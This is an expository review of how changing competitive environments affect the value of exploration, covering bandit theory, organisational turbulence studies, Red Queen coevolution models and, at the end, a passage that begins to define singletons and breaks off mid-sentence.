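# Whether competitive environments ever stop changing, and what that would do to exploration

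## Why a changing environment rewards exploration

Competing organisms, firms, armies and computer programs all have to choose between exploitation, which means using the option that is best on present knowledge, and exploration, which means spending effort on options whose payoffs they do not yet know. March (1991), an organisation theorist, gave this trade-off its usual form in management research, which is that a firm exploring new alternatives gets better at its existing ones more slowly. How useful exploration is depends on whether the environment changes. An environment is stationary if the average payoff of each action stays the same over time, and nonstationary if it changes.

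Some change in a competitive environment comes from outside the competition, as when rain fails, a seam of ore runs out, or the price of oil doubles. The rest comes from rivals, as when a predator gets faster, a shop across the road cuts its prices, or an opponent works out how to counter a favourite opening. Outside change would continue even if nobody competed, but change made by rivals lasts only as long as the rivals keep changing. Whether they ever stop is an open question.

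Defining a changing environment as one where "the payoff changes over time" is ambiguous, because the same environment can be described as changing or as fixed. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023) give an example with two actions in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*. The first succeeds 80% of the time. The second has a chance of success that jumps at random to either 0 or 1 in every period. That chance changes constantly, but an agent using the action couldn't tell it from a fair coin, whose odds never change. The three researchers therefore want a definition that classifies environments by what an agent could experience in them, regardless of the hidden quantities in a modeller's description. In practice, change counts only if it lasts long enough for an agent to learn something from it, because an agent can't distinguish faster change from noise.

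Min and Russo (2023) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* that "stationary" has another meaning in probability theory, where a process is stationary if its statistics look the same whenever one starts watching. Weather that keeps varying around the same long-run pattern is stationary in that sense, but nonstationary for a farmer who must decide what to sow this year. An environment could therefore settle into a steady statistical pattern and still reward exploration. Predictable change, such as a nightly fall in takings, gives an agent less reason to keep exploring, because it can learn the timetable once and then act on it.

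### Fixed payoffs: the loss grows as log T

The bandit problem reduces the trade-off to a repeated choice. A player faces K slot machine arms, each with an unknown average payoff. In each of T periods, the player pulls one arm and sees only what that arm pays. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, thought clinical trials were a worthier setting, with K treatments of unknown value and many patients to treat in sequence.

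The usual score is regret, the gap between what the player would earn on average by always pulling the best arm and what the player actually earns on average. Each pull of an inferior arm j adds μ* − μ_j to the regret, where μ* is the best arm's mean reward and μ_j is arm j's. So regret is the sum, over the inferior arms, of (μ* − μ_j) times the expected number of pulls of arm j.

Lai and Robbins proved a lower bound on this loss. If a rule's regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T, whatever the payoffs, then in the long run the rule must pull each inferior arm j at least about (log T)/I_j times. I_j, the Kullback–Leibler number, measures how strongly a single observation of arm j indicates that it is not as good as the best arm. Regret therefore grows at least in proportion to log T, and Lai and Robbins constructed rules whose regret grows no faster.

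The logarithm comes from how many pulls it takes to rule out the possibility that an inferior arm is slightly better than all the others, which the player can learn only by pulling it. A player who gives up on an arm too soon will sometimes abandon the best one after a run of bad luck, and then lose out for the rest of the T periods. To keep that risk small, the chance of error has to shrink roughly as 1/T. The chance of a misleading run falls exponentially with the number of pulls, so roughly log T pulls are enough.

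Suppose one arm pays off 60% of the time and the other 50%. The formula then gives about 49 × log T pulls of the worse arm, or roughly 450 in the first 10,000 periods and 680 in the first million. Its share of all pulls falls from 4.5% to less than 0.07%. Exploration never quite stops even here, because Lai and Robbins's rule adds an allowance for uncertainty to a neglected arm's estimated payoff, and that allowance grows slowly until the arm is tried again. But the trials come further apart over time, and the share of periods they take up goes to zero.

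### Changing payoffs: the loss grows as V^(1/3) T^(2/3)

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let each arm's average payoff change over time. They limit the total change to V, where the total is the sum, over all T periods, of the largest change in any arm's average payoff from one period to the next. Within that limit, the averages may drift or jump. The player's loss is now measured against an oracle who knows the best arm in every period. For a given number of arms, the smallest loss that any player can guarantee grows as V^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to constant factors.

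Their proof uses a hard case in which time is divided into blocks of D periods. In each block, one arm, chosen at random, has an average reward of 1/2 + ε, and the rest have an average reward of 1/2.

- If ε is about 1/√D, then D pulls are too few to find the good arm reliably. The player loses about √D per block, and T/√D over all the blocks.
- Shorter blocks hurt the player more, but each new block uses up about ε of the permitted movement. There are T/D blocks, so (T/D) × ε can be at most V, which makes the shortest possible block about (T/V)^(2/3) periods long.
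- Putting that length into T/√D gives V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

A simple policy comes close to this limit by running a standard bandit method for one block, discarding everything it has learned, and starting again. Besbes and colleagues describe a second trade-off here, between remembering and forgetting. A long record averages out luck, but much of it may be out of date.

With V = 1 and a million periods, the worst case for changing payoffs, V^(1/3) T^(2/3), is 10,000. The worst case for fixed payoffs, where the arms may be almost equally good, grows as √T, which is 1,000, so change makes the worst case about ten times as bad. The difference is roughly seven-hundredfold when compared with log T, which is about 14, but that comparison is less fair because the logarithm applies to fixed payoffs with a clear gap between them.

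In a changing world exploration never stops, but the share of time it takes depends on how fast V grows relative to T. If V stays fixed while T grows, there is less change per period on average, and the loss per period shrinks as (V/T)^(1/3). Exploration then takes a falling share of the time. If the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, V grows in proportion to T, and so does the total loss. Only in this case does exploration take a constant share of effort for ever. Whether a competitive environment ever stops changing therefore depends on whether V levels off or keeps growing in proportion to T.

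The player may not be able to tell whether change has stopped. In one of their simulations, Besbes and colleagues put all the movement into the first third of the run and held the payoffs still afterwards. The policy kept restarting on schedule, and its loss still grew at about the T^(2/3) rate. A player who does not know that change is over keeps exploring to check for it. Keskin and Zeevi (2015), who studied a seller setting prices while demand shifts, found that the seller can lose more revenue from gradual change than from sudden change, because gradual change may go unnoticed. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, showed that low noise makes estimation easier, but the player must still monitor arms that may have improved since they were last tried. Zhang also showed that, even when payoffs carry no noise, a single policy meant for every level of change incurs a worst-case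 penalty for not knowing how much change to expect, and that this penalty grows at least as fast as (T/K)^(1/4).

These bounds hold for any cause of changing payoffs, such as rainfall, that does not respond to the player's choices. They may not hold against a rival who watches the player and reacts.

### Change can be too fast to be worth following

More change can make exploration less worthwhile, because it shortens the time a discovery stays useful. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, call this the durability of information and illustrate it with two coins that each pay $1 on heads. The first lands heads 99% of the time. The second always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, but in each period there is a 99% chance that a new coin of the same kind replaces it. One toss reveals which way the second coin lands,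 but by the next period that knowledge is almost certainly worthless. The best policy is to toss only the first coin, which earns an average of 99 cents a period. Thompson sampling, a popular bandit method that picks each option about as often as that option seems likely to be best, keeps trying the second coin and earns an average of at most 75 cents.

Suppose a search uses 10 units of resources and has a 1/2 chance of finding an improvement that yields 1 unit per period. The improvement lasts until the environment changes, which happens with probability h in each period, so it lasts 1/h periods on average. The expected gain from a search is then 0.5/h units, and searching is worthwhile only if this exceeds 10, which requires h to be below 0.05. Since half of all searches fail, each success takes 20 units on average. The last column of the table spreads those 20 units over the life of the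 improvement, assuming that a search takes no time.

| Chance of change per period (h) | Average life of an improvement | Expected gain from one search | Gain less cost | Spending on search per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | endless | unlimited | unlimited | falls to zero after one success |
| 0.01 | 100 periods | 50 | 40 | 0.2 |
| 0.04 | 25 periods | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 10 periods | 5 | −5 | none |

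At h = 0, one success ends the search permanently. At h = 0.01, the agent has to find a new improvement about every 100 periods, and doing so is well worth it. At h = 0.1, the agent should keep what it has instead of searching. A single search is worth most when nothing ever changes, but the amount of searching worth doing over time is greatest at moderate rates of change. That amount rises with h, then drops to zero at the threshold.

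In general, the threshold is the chance of success times the value of an improvement, divided by the cost of a search. If a search costs 1 instead of 10, searching is worthwhile up to h = 0.5. A change that ruins the agent's present method, rather than only cancelling the last improvement, also makes finding a new method more valuable. What counts as "moderate" therefore depends on the cost of a search and how much the agent stands to gain.

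Posen and Levinthal (2012), in *Chasing a Moving Target*, tested the same idea on a richer model. They simulated 25,000 organisations, each choosing among ten options for 500 periods, under five strategies ranging from pure exploitation to heavy exploration. They varied the probability of a shock in each period from 0 to 32%. When a shock occurred, each option had a 50% chance of having its probability of success reset. As shocks became more likely, the best strategy at first became more exploratory, then less exploratory over most of the range. Shocks made old knowledge obsolete, which favours exploration, but they also shortened the useful life of new knowledge, and beyond a low level of turbulence the second effect outweighed the first.

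Their example comes from the car industry. When oil prices rose after 2007, General Motors moved resources into the Volt, its electric car. By the time the Volt reached the market in 2010, oil prices had fallen again and buyers in a recession wanted something cheaper. Ford had put more of its effort into refining engines it already understood. One episode involving two firms proves little, but it shows how conditions can change again before a sensible response to the first change is ready.

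In *Pack Light on the Move*, LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014) reran the model and disputed its hill-shaped curve relating turbulence to the best degree of exploration. The simulated organisations averaged over their whole history, including evidence that shocks had made worthless, and 500 periods was too short to reach a steady state. Over 5,000 periods, the original learning rule did badly under even slight turbulence and no better than random choice under the heaviest. They substituted a rule that tends to drop the older half of its record when the two halves conflict, and that also resets neglected options. With that rule, the best degree of exploration fell as turbulence rose, and the curve had looked like a hill only because of its first point, which had no turbulence.

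This correction strengthens the case against "more change, more exploration", but the table still shows less searching in a world that never changes than in one that changes slowly. The correction also fits the table better than it may seem to, because both simulation studies measured how willing an organisation is to act against its current beliefs, while the table shows how much searching goes on. Searching can increase without any increase in that willingness. Posen and Levinthal found that turbulence flattens beliefs about which option is best, so organisations switch more often without changing strategy.

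Research on pricing supports the same conclusion. In *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment* (1999), Godfrey Keller and Sven Rady modelled a monopolist facing an unknown demand curve that changes at random. They found two regimes with a sudden jump between them: the firm either experiments to the extreme and tracks demand well, or experiments moderately and tracks it poorly. In *Market experimentation in a dynamic differentiated-goods duopoly* (1999), they found that two competing firms are most likely to experiment when the environment changes often enough, but not too often.

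Most of this work leaves out rivals, which is a large gap. Posen and Levinthal modelled organisations that did not affect one another's payoffs, and named competitive interaction as a subject for later research. In a real contest, a rival can copy or counter a discovery, which ends its advantage just as an outside change would. Competitors therefore help set h for one another. If they respond very fast, searching may not be worthwhile. If they stop responding and nothing outside changes either, h falls to zero and there is no need to search again after one success.

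### Where the question comes from

Much of the interest in whether competitive environments ever stop changing comes from a worry about the far future. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asked whether unchecked competition might eliminate the things people value while producing ever more capable agents. In the scenario he called "All-Work-And-No-Fun", play, art, humour, friendship and similar things disappear because they no longer help anyone compete. People enjoy these things because the dispositions behind them were useful to their ancestors, but Bostrom saw no guarantee that those dispositions would stay useful. Minds running on computers could copy themselves almost instantly, and those willing to give up leisure for repetitive work might soon outnumber the others. Bostrom used the scenario to challenge the confidence that evolution leads somewhere good, and did not predict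 that it would happen.

Bostrom considered the hopeful possibility that art and play might survive as extravagant displays, which, like a peacock's tail, advertise qualities that are hard to fake. He had several doubts. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, and copied minds would not need sex to reproduce. Auditors might verify an agent's qualities directly, using fewer resources. And many extravagant displays, such as the ceremonial destruction of property, have no value in themselves.

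A different reply is that curiosity and play are exploration drives, which competition itself rewards. They lead an animal or a person to try things with no immediate return, and some of those things turn out to work. This reply covers tinkering and games better than poetry, and it depends on the premise that competition keeps rewarding exploration. By the arithmetic above, exploration remains worthwhile only while the environment keeps changing, and not too fast. The premise may hold if rivals keep changing the environment forever.

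There are three proposals for how a competitive environment could stop changing. One actor could gain control of everything that matters, leaving no rivals to make changes. Competition could settle into a stable equilibrium in which newcomers with different strategies can't establish themselves. Or there could be no useful technology left to discover, even for those still willing to search.

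## The view that rivals keep the environment changing for ever

Leigh Van Valen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Chicago, made the classic case for endless change in *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973). A species' environment consists largely of other species. When one of them gets better at catching food or escaping predators, conditions get worse for the others, which must adapt or die out. Their adaptations then make conditions worse for the first. Van Valen called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place.

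Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues explain in *Running with the Red Queen* (2014) that most biologists before Van Valen thought of evolution as climbing a hill. A species would climb towards the best design for its physical surroundings, slow down near the top, and stop until those surroundings changed. In Van Valen's view, other species keep reshaping the hill, so evolution would continue even if the climate never changed.

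### The evidence from extinction rates

Van Valen's evidence came from fossils. For many groups of organisms, he counted how many genera or families had lasted at least a given length of time, and plotted the counts on a logarithmic scale. The points for each group lay close to a straight line, so an old genus seemed to be as much at risk of extinction as a new one in the same group. If 10% of the genera in a group die out every million years, then 900 out of 1,000 remain after one million years, 349 after ten million and 122 after twenty million. These counts form a straight line on a logarithmic scale because each million years removes the same proportion. If long-established genera were safer, the line would flatten out. The slopes differ between groups because some die out faster than others.

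If species were adapting to fixed conditions, a genus with ten million years of adaptation behind it should be less likely to go extinct than a new one, but Van Valen found that it isn't. He inferred that conditions get worse about as fast as species adapt to them, and he held rivals responsible. To explain why the pace stays steady, he assumed that the energy available to living things is roughly constant, so whatever one species gains, others must lose. He developed this premise in *Evolution as a zero-sum game for energy*, where he measured fitness by the energy a species has for expansion instead of by its number of offspring. If the premise holds, every improvement puts pressure on some other species, and average fitness never rises.

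The extinction curves support much less than this. A constant risk of extinction would also appear if rivals played no part and droughts, eruptions and changes in sea level killed genera at random, however well adapted they were. The curves record extinctions and don't directly show whether the survivors were adapting. Palaeontologists have also disputed whether the risk is constant. In *Taxonomic survivorship curves*, Van Valen listed several critics and conceded only that his threshold for rejecting poor data had been a little too lenient.

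*Decline in extinction rates and scale invariance in the fossil record* reports that the intensity of extinction across life as a whole has fallen approximately in inverse proportion to time over roughly the last 540 million years. This doesn't refute Van Valen's law, which compares old and young members of the same group. But it is evidence against any claim that living things have made conditions worse for one another at a steady rate throughout their history.

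Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, accept that other organisms are important causes of natural selection but reject most of what Van Valen concluded from it. They point out that many fossil species show no adaptive change for tens of thousands to millions of years. They think most species are good enough for their circumstances but not finely tuned to them. Mussels, for example, grow faster and larger below the tide line, but predators keep them scarce there, so most live in the poorer habitat between the tides. Organisms can also cope with new conditions without evolving, by learning or by growing defences only when they need them.

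Vermeij and Roopnarine's objection to the zero-sum premise matters most here. Species can enlarge the supply of resources as well as divide it, because cooperation between them raises the productivity of a whole ecosystem. One species can therefore gain without the others losing an equal amount. Their point about fossils is less decisive. Biologists would most expect to find an arms race in immune defences and parasites' ways of evading them, which fossils preserve much less well than shells and bones.

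Endless change doesn't require the zero-sum premise. *Eco-evolutionary Red Queen dynamics regulate biodiversity in a metabolite-driven microbial system* describes a looser version of the hypothesis, which many biologists now use. In this version, one species' evolution only has to alter the pressures on others, whose responses then alter the pressures on the first. The change can go back and forth or keep going in one direction. This still leaves the question of why the responses would never die down.

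### Why success attracts countermeasures

One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy's success depends on how common it and its rivals are. Suppose a virus can infect only one strain of plankton. Nine in ten cells it meets are suitable hosts if that strain makes up 90% of the population, but only one in a hundred if it makes up 1%. A strain that takes over therefore becomes the most rewarding target for every parasite, predator and competitor able to specialise against it, while rare strains are seldom targeted. Similarly, in politics, weaker parties band together against whoever is winning.

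Plankton are a good test of whether competition always ends with one best design, because they compete severely for light and a few nutrients in water that looks almost uniform. If it did, the ocean should contain a single kind of plankton, but it contains thousands. Frequency-dependent selection is one likely reason. Another is that a cell has limited energy, so whatever it uses for armour it can't use for growth, and putting more energy into any one ability helps less and less. Each new species can also be food or shelter for others, which creates new niches.

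Changes that don't come from the competitors themselves may also explain part of this variety. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, who called this variety the paradox of the plankton in 1961, suggested that conditions in the water change before any one species has time to outcompete the others.

A larger gap in the argument is that variety does not imply change. Frequency-dependent selection can hold a population at a fixed mixture of strains, because each strain grows when it is rarer than its share of that mixture and shrinks when it is more common. The plankton argument is therefore good evidence against a single winner, but weak evidence that novelty continues for ever.

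A second argument is that competition could keep shaping what agents want even if they can plan. A clever agent with any goals could copy whatever strategy wins, gather resources, and pursue its own goals later. Competition would then stop favouring some goals over others. But the agent would have to make sure that its later self, its copies and its successors still shared its goals, which takes effort. Agents that care less about what their successors want can experiment more freely with new designs and spread faster. Similarly, several countries had more influence on the world by founding colonies that later broke away than they would have had by staying at home. If the most successful agents tolerate some drift in their goals, then drift keeps supplying new variants for competition to select among.

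One person's informal estimate, made without a model, puts the chance that competition continues in this way, at least weakly, above 30%. If agents can easily check their copies, as computer programs perhaps could, the most successful amount of drift may be close to zero. Competition can also continue without changing anything, as when two shops match each other's prices year after year.

### When each advance provokes a big enough reply

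Mathematical models can show when species will keep evolving in response to one another. In *Coevolution in Ecosystems* (1984), Nils Stenseth and John Maynard Smith modelled lag load, the distance between a species as it is and the best it could be in its present surroundings. A species evolves quickly when its lag is large and slows down as it approaches the best design, but evolution in other species moves that design further away. Their model allowed both endless evolution and stasis, depending on how the species affected one another. Wortel, Peters and Stenseth note in *Coupled Fast and Slow Feedbacks Lead to Continual Evolution* (2019) that Stenseth and Maynard Smith could not translate the conditions that decide the outcome into ecological terms.

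A stripped-down version with two equally matched species makes the logic clearer. Let each have a lag L, and let each reduce its own lag at the rate kL by evolving. Suppose that every unit of progress by one species adds b units to the other's lag. The lag then changes at the rate

dL/dt = (b − 1)kL.

- If b is below 1, each advance provokes a smaller advance in reply, and the lag shrinks towards zero. With b = 0.9, each species makes total progress equal to ten times its starting lag, since the total is L/(1 − b), and evolution then fades out.
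- If b is above 1, both species fall further and further behind, until one of them dies out.
- If b is exactly 1, the lag stays constant and both species evolve at the same pace for ever.

In this version, endless evolution needs an exact balance, which a zero-sum rule would supply because each species' progress would set its rival back by the same amount. The criticism of that rule is therefore serious. If cooperation and spare resources reduce the rival's loss even slightly, b falls below 1 and evolution slows to a stop. In the terms of the bandit problem, the total change V then levels off, whereas with b = 1 it grows in proportion to time. Fuller models can produce endless evolution without an exact balance, for example by letting the number of species adjust.

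The lag-load model also assumes that a better design always exists. In models of predators and prey, endless escalation depends on unbounded traits, which are always better when they are more extreme. Suppose that a faster gazelle always does better, without losing any other ability. Gazelles and cheetahs will then get faster for ever. If speed instead requires long, light legs that break more easily, each species settles at a compromise and the models reach stasis. When a model contains both kinds of trait, the unbounded ones keep escalating while the constrained ones settle. No real animal can be infinitely fast, so unbounded traits may not exist. An occasional innovation can still loosen a constraint and start a new burst of change.

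Vermeij and Roopnarine used a simple game with three species to test how easily races stop. Each species has one trait, and a change in it pushes each of the other two species' traits in either the same direction or the opposite one. That makes six links with two possible settings each, or 64 games. The researchers altered one species and followed the effects. All three species kept changing in one direction in only three of the games. In eight more, only the two species they had not altered kept changing. In the other 53, every species' trait ended up either standing still or moving back and forth.

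From this count they concluded that fewer than 5% of three-species interactions should fit the Red Queen. The figure depends on two unlikely assumptions, that all 64 patterns are equally common in nature and that every link is equally strong. They also counted back-and-forth movement as stasis, because its average change is zero. But for an agent choosing what to do next, payoffs that swing back and forth are still changing, even if predictably.

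### Which kinds of rivalry last

Van Valen treated all struggles over energy alike, but Brockhurst and colleagues argue that some last longer than others. Ordinary competitors tend to evolve away from each other. Two bird species that eat the same seeds may come to specialise in large and small ones, and after that neither has much effect on the other. Firms in the same market can also move apart by serving different customers.

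Predators and prey stay in conflict, but the pressure on them is often unequal. A rabbit that loses a chase loses its life, while the fox only loses a meal. Brockhurst and colleagues expect lasting races mainly where the pressure is about equally strong on both sides, as it is for most parasites and hosts. They distinguish three forms:

- In the fluctuating form, parasites adapt to whichever host type is common, that type declines, and a rare type takes its place until parasites catch up with it.
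- In the escalatory form, both sides push the same trait further, as with a plant's poison and an insect's tolerance of it. Such a race can end in a stable balance or with an extinction. It can also go into reverse when the extreme traits become too expensive, and then begin again.
- In the chase form, the victim changes in any of many possible directions and the pursuer follows.

These forms reward different kinds of exploration. The fluctuating form can go on indefinitely with only a handful of types, each of which becomes useful again after a while. A lineage that keeps its old defences in reserve will do as well as one that develops new ones, probably using fewer resources. Only the chase form constantly rewards untried strategies. If the winning strategy keeps changing, the winners may therefore be old strategies returning rather than new ones.

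Fluctuations can also end by chance. Schenk, Schulenburg and Traulsen (2020), in *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?*, point out that many models assume an infinite population. In a finite one, a type that is rare at the bottom of its cycle may disappear by chance, and only a new mutation or a migrant can bring it back. A craft or military technique that only a few people still remember can be lost in the same way.

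### Symmetry, delay and rugged landscapes

The lag-load model had left open whether evolution in a community of many species continues or reaches stasis. Nordbotten and Stenseth (2016), in *Asymmetric ecological conditions favor Red-Queen type of continued evolution over stasis*, showed analytically that either can happen, depending on how symmetric the interactions between species are. Stasis is more likely when two species affect each other in the same way, as when they compete equally for the same food. Unequal effects favour continued evolution. The result covers interactions of one fairly simple mathematical form.

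When competitors' effects on each other are symmetric, there is often a single quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that every successful change increases. The community can then never return to an earlier state, and each gain makes the next one harder to find. When the effects aren't symmetric, there may be no such quantity. A can displace B, B can displace C, and C can displace A, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the community can keep changing without getting closer to any maximum.

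Asymmetric competition can cause endless change, but doesn't always. *Evolution to alternative levels of stable diversity leaves areas of niche space unexplored* describes simulations in which species compete unequally and evolve in two traits. Most randomly chosen competition settings led to a stable community, but some led to endless cycles. Models with more traits can also produce chaos, in which change never settles into a repeating pattern.

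Differences in timing can also keep change going. Wortel and colleagues proved that a single evolving species will keep changing if it has a fast positive feedback and a slow negative one. They give the example of a species that can live on either of two hosts, only one of which can build up defences. The fast feedback arises because individuals that choose the same host find mates more easily, which makes the more popular host more attractive. The slow feedback comes from the defences. When most of the population lives on the host that can defend itself, its defences slowly rise until they outweigh the advantage of finding mates easily, and the population switches to the other host. The defences then slowly decline, and eventually the population switches back.

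The cycles depend on the delay. In one simulation by Wortel and colleagues, defences and mutations that were slow compared with population growth produced endless cycles. When they made the defences 200 times as fast, and mutations too, the population settled into a fixed mixture. Without mutation, one type died out and could not return. They also modified an existing model in which two competitors chase each other endlessly. The chase stopped when they allowed each population to contain several types at once, and started again when they slowed one competitor tenfold.

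Their proof is unusually general because it doesn't depend on particular equations. It gives conditions sufficient to keep evolution going, but none that guarantee it will stop. A cycle between two hosts is also about the easiest kind of change to learn. When Wortel and colleagues simulated a species with two traits, each with its own slow feedback, the cycles became irregular, so learning a timetable would be much less useful.

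Stuart Kauffman and Sonke Johnsen also modelled the difficulty of the search in *Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos* (1991). In their model, the fitness that a species gets from each of its traits depends on K of its other traits and on C traits of each species it interacts with. A larger K makes a species' fitness landscape more rugged, with many separate peaks. With a larger C, a change in one species deforms the others' landscapes more. Each species tries random changes to one trait at a time and keeps those that raise its fitness.

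If K is large compared with C multiplied by the number of partners, the species soon freeze into a Nash equilibrium, a state in which none of them can gain by changing alone. A rugged landscape almost always has a peak nearby where a species can stop, and small deformations don't dislodge it. If K is small, the species keep pursuing moving peaks for very long periods. But the frozen state is an equilibrium only for changes to one trait at a time. A species that could change five traits together might find something better and set the others moving again. Whether the species appear to have stopped for good may therefore sometimes depend on how many traits they can change at once.

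### Adding newcomers one at a time

Mahadevan and Fisher (2024), in *Continual Evolution in Nonreciprocal Ecological Models*, asked what happens over very long periods when many closely related strains of microbe compete while outside conditions stay constant. They start with one strain and add new ones with randomly chosen traits, one at a time, waiting for the population sizes to stop changing before each addition. A strain that dies out cannot return. Most earlier models either brought all the strains together at the start or let extinct ones return.

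Whether a newcomer can establish itself depends on its growth rate when it is still rare. In the simpler versions of the model, this rate has three parts:

growth rate of newcomer = general fitness + effect of the other strains − community average.

General fitness is an advantage that a strain has in any community, such as an efficient metabolism. The second part of a strain's fitness depends on which other strains are present, so it changes whenever the community does. A new strain spreads if the two parts add up to a positive total. Mahadevan and Fisher call the chance of this the invasion probability and use it to distinguish the possible outcomes. It stays level in what they call the Red Queen phase, where strains keep replacing one another, and keeps falling in the alternative.

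#### Strains that affect each other directly

In the first type of model, called Lotka–Volterra, each strain directly raises or lowers the growth of every other. A symmetry parameter, γ (gamma), measures how the effect of strain A on strain B relates to the effect of B on A. At γ = 1 the two effects are identical, at 0 they are unrelated, and at −1 they are opposite, as when a predator gains what its prey loses.

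When γ is below about 0.65, the community reaches the Red Queen phase. On average one strain dies out for each one that gets in, so the number of strains stays about level while the community's membership changes completely. Mahadevan and Fisher exactly solved the simplest case for large communities, in which γ = 0 and strains do not differ in general fitness. The number of strains is then about 0.58 × Q², where Q measures how strongly each strain limits its own growth. With Q = 20, that is about 230 strains, and the average strain survives about 230 successful invasions.

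Above about 0.65, the community enters what Mahadevan and Fisher call the oligarch phase. A few strains come to make up a large share of the population, and newcomers succeed more and more rarely. The oligarchs still replace one another, but under constant outside conditions this turnover slows without limit, so the phase is a form of stasis.

Mahadevan and Fisher offer a partial explanation. To get into a community dominated by one strain, a newcomer usually needs that strain's presence to help it grow. When γ is high, the newcomer tends to help the dominant strain in return, so successful entrants strengthen it. Similarly, a software company that can only get started by selling through a large platform can make that platform more valuable. Mahadevan and Fisher acknowledge that this doesn't explain why oligarchs ever fall.

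To tell the two phases apart, an observer would have to record how often newcomers succeed, because the number of strains stays roughly steady in both. A community's history also affects how it behaves. When Mahadevan and Fisher let a community evolve above the threshold and then suddenly lowered γ below it, a handful of oligarchs kept their positions while the strains around them turned over steadily.

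The threshold of 0.65 comes from one family of random models and applies when strains have equal general fitness. Mahadevan and Fisher have not worked out how it changes when general fitness differs. Nobody has a way to measure γ for an industry or an arms race, so the threshold can't be applied to either. The more general result is that strongly mutual effects can almost stop change even while many competitors survive.

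#### Strains that compete through resources

In the second type of model, strains affect one another only by consuming shared resources. Each strain has one set of numbers for how much it consumes of each resource and another for how much it grows on each. If the two sets match perfectly, evolution keeps increasing a single quantity shared by the whole community, and it gets slower and slower. With any mismatch, Mahadevan and Fisher found continual turnover and no oligarch phase. Some mismatch is almost certain in nature, because real organisms convert different foods into growth with different efficiencies. This result is therefore the best theoretical support for Van Valen's conclusion, and it doesn't require parasites, predators or unbounded escalation.

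This view requires general fitness to have a limit, or at least very high values to be rare enough. If extremely fit strains appear too often, the community shrinks to a single strain, which lasts until a fitter one replaces it.

The Red Queen phase also says very little about how often newcomers get in:

| Model | Turnover | Chance that a random newcomer gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effects, γ = 0, equal general fitness | steady | about 1/2 |
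| Simplified resource model, 200 resources, moderate differences in general fitness | steady | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Full resource model, 50 resources, imperfect match | steady | about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ |
| Direct effects, γ above about 0.65 | ever slower | falls without limit |
| Resource models with a perfect match | ever slower | falls without limit |

The invasion probabilities are tiny because strains in a community that has evolved for a long time have exceptionally high general fitness, and a random newcomer almost never comes close. Mahadevan and Fisher regard the most extreme values as an artefact of drawing traits from a bell curve, which they did for convenience. A bell curve has no upper limit but makes very high values extremely rare. If general fitness has a maximum instead, the invasion probability in the steady state can be much higher. Even so, the first three communities in the table are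 all in the Red Queen phase.

The change is steady when time is measured in successful invasions, as Mahadevan and Fisher measure it. To save computing time, their simulations generate only newcomers that will succeed. If the invasion probability is 10⁻¹⁵ and a million newcomers try each year, one succeeds every billion years on average. The community would never stop changing, but it would change so slowly that anyone living in it would think it had stopped long ago.

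### What a newcomer's chances imply for exploration

The invasion probability resembles the chance that a search will succeed, with a mutant strain as the untested option and its establishment as the reward. If the analogy holds, endless change is not enough to make exploration worthwhile. In the earlier search example, a search used 10 units and an improvement yielded 1 unit per period. If the chance of success is 10⁻¹⁵ instead of 1/2, the improvement has to last 10¹⁶ periods for the search to be worthwhile. The total change V grows in proportion to time in such a world, but so slowly that an agent would lose almost nothing by ignoring it.

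Established strains last longer where newcomers rarely succeed, which partly makes up for the low chance of success. The simplified resource model in the table supports about 100 strains, so each survives about 100 successful invasions. If all competitors together try one newcomer per period, and each newcomer's chance of success is exactly 10⁻¹⁵, a successful strain lasts 10¹⁷ periods on average. The expected gain from one attempt is then 100 units, well above the 10 units it uses. If they try 100 newcomers per period, the expected gain falls to 1 unit, and searching is no longer worthwhile. The chance of success cancels out of this calculation, so the result depends on how many others are searching. However, the longer survival only helps an agent with unlimited patience. One that cares about the next million periods can expect at most a billionth of a unit from each attempt.

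The analogy leaves out deliberate search. The newcomers in these calculations have random traits, but people rarely design products or battle plans at random. Mahadevan and Fisher also give a formula for newcomers that resemble an established strain. If a random newcomer's chance is 10⁻¹⁵, the formula gives about 2 in a million for a newcomer whose traits have a correlation of 0.5 with those of an established strain, and about 3% at a correlation of 0.9. These figures are for a fixed community, and Mahadevan and Fisher have not yet analysed very small mutations in detail. Still, even crudely modifying something that already works greatly improves the odds, and an agent that understood why it worked could presumably do better.

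Memory would also help. In the Red Queen phase, an extinct strain would have a substantial chance of re-establishing itself once the community had changed enough, because it was good enough to succeed before. This can't happen in the model, where extinction is permanent. But firms and armies can keep records, and when almost every random novelty fails, retrying old successes may be a much better use of effort than looking for new ones.

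The models also leave out foresight. A mutation occurs whether or not rivals will soon counter it. Firms, however, may all stop searching if they expect rivals to copy them quickly, even though a newcomer would have had a good chance of succeeding. Foresight can also speed up change, since a competitor that expects a threat may start looking for a response before its rival acts.

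## The view that one dominant actor would end the competition

All the models of endless change so far have several competitors, none of which can permanently shut out the others. If one competitor did shut out the rest, the environment would change only through outside events and that actor's own choices.

Japan's government once came close to ending competition on a small scale. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) write in *AGI and Lock-in* that Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The government could suppress a useful weapon only while it had no rivals.

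### What counts as a singleton

Such a dominant actor is usually called a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

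Whether an actor counts as a singleton depends on which others are within its reach. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or aliens nearby. Many singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect one another.

A world state is only one form, because Bostrom uses "agency" very broadly:

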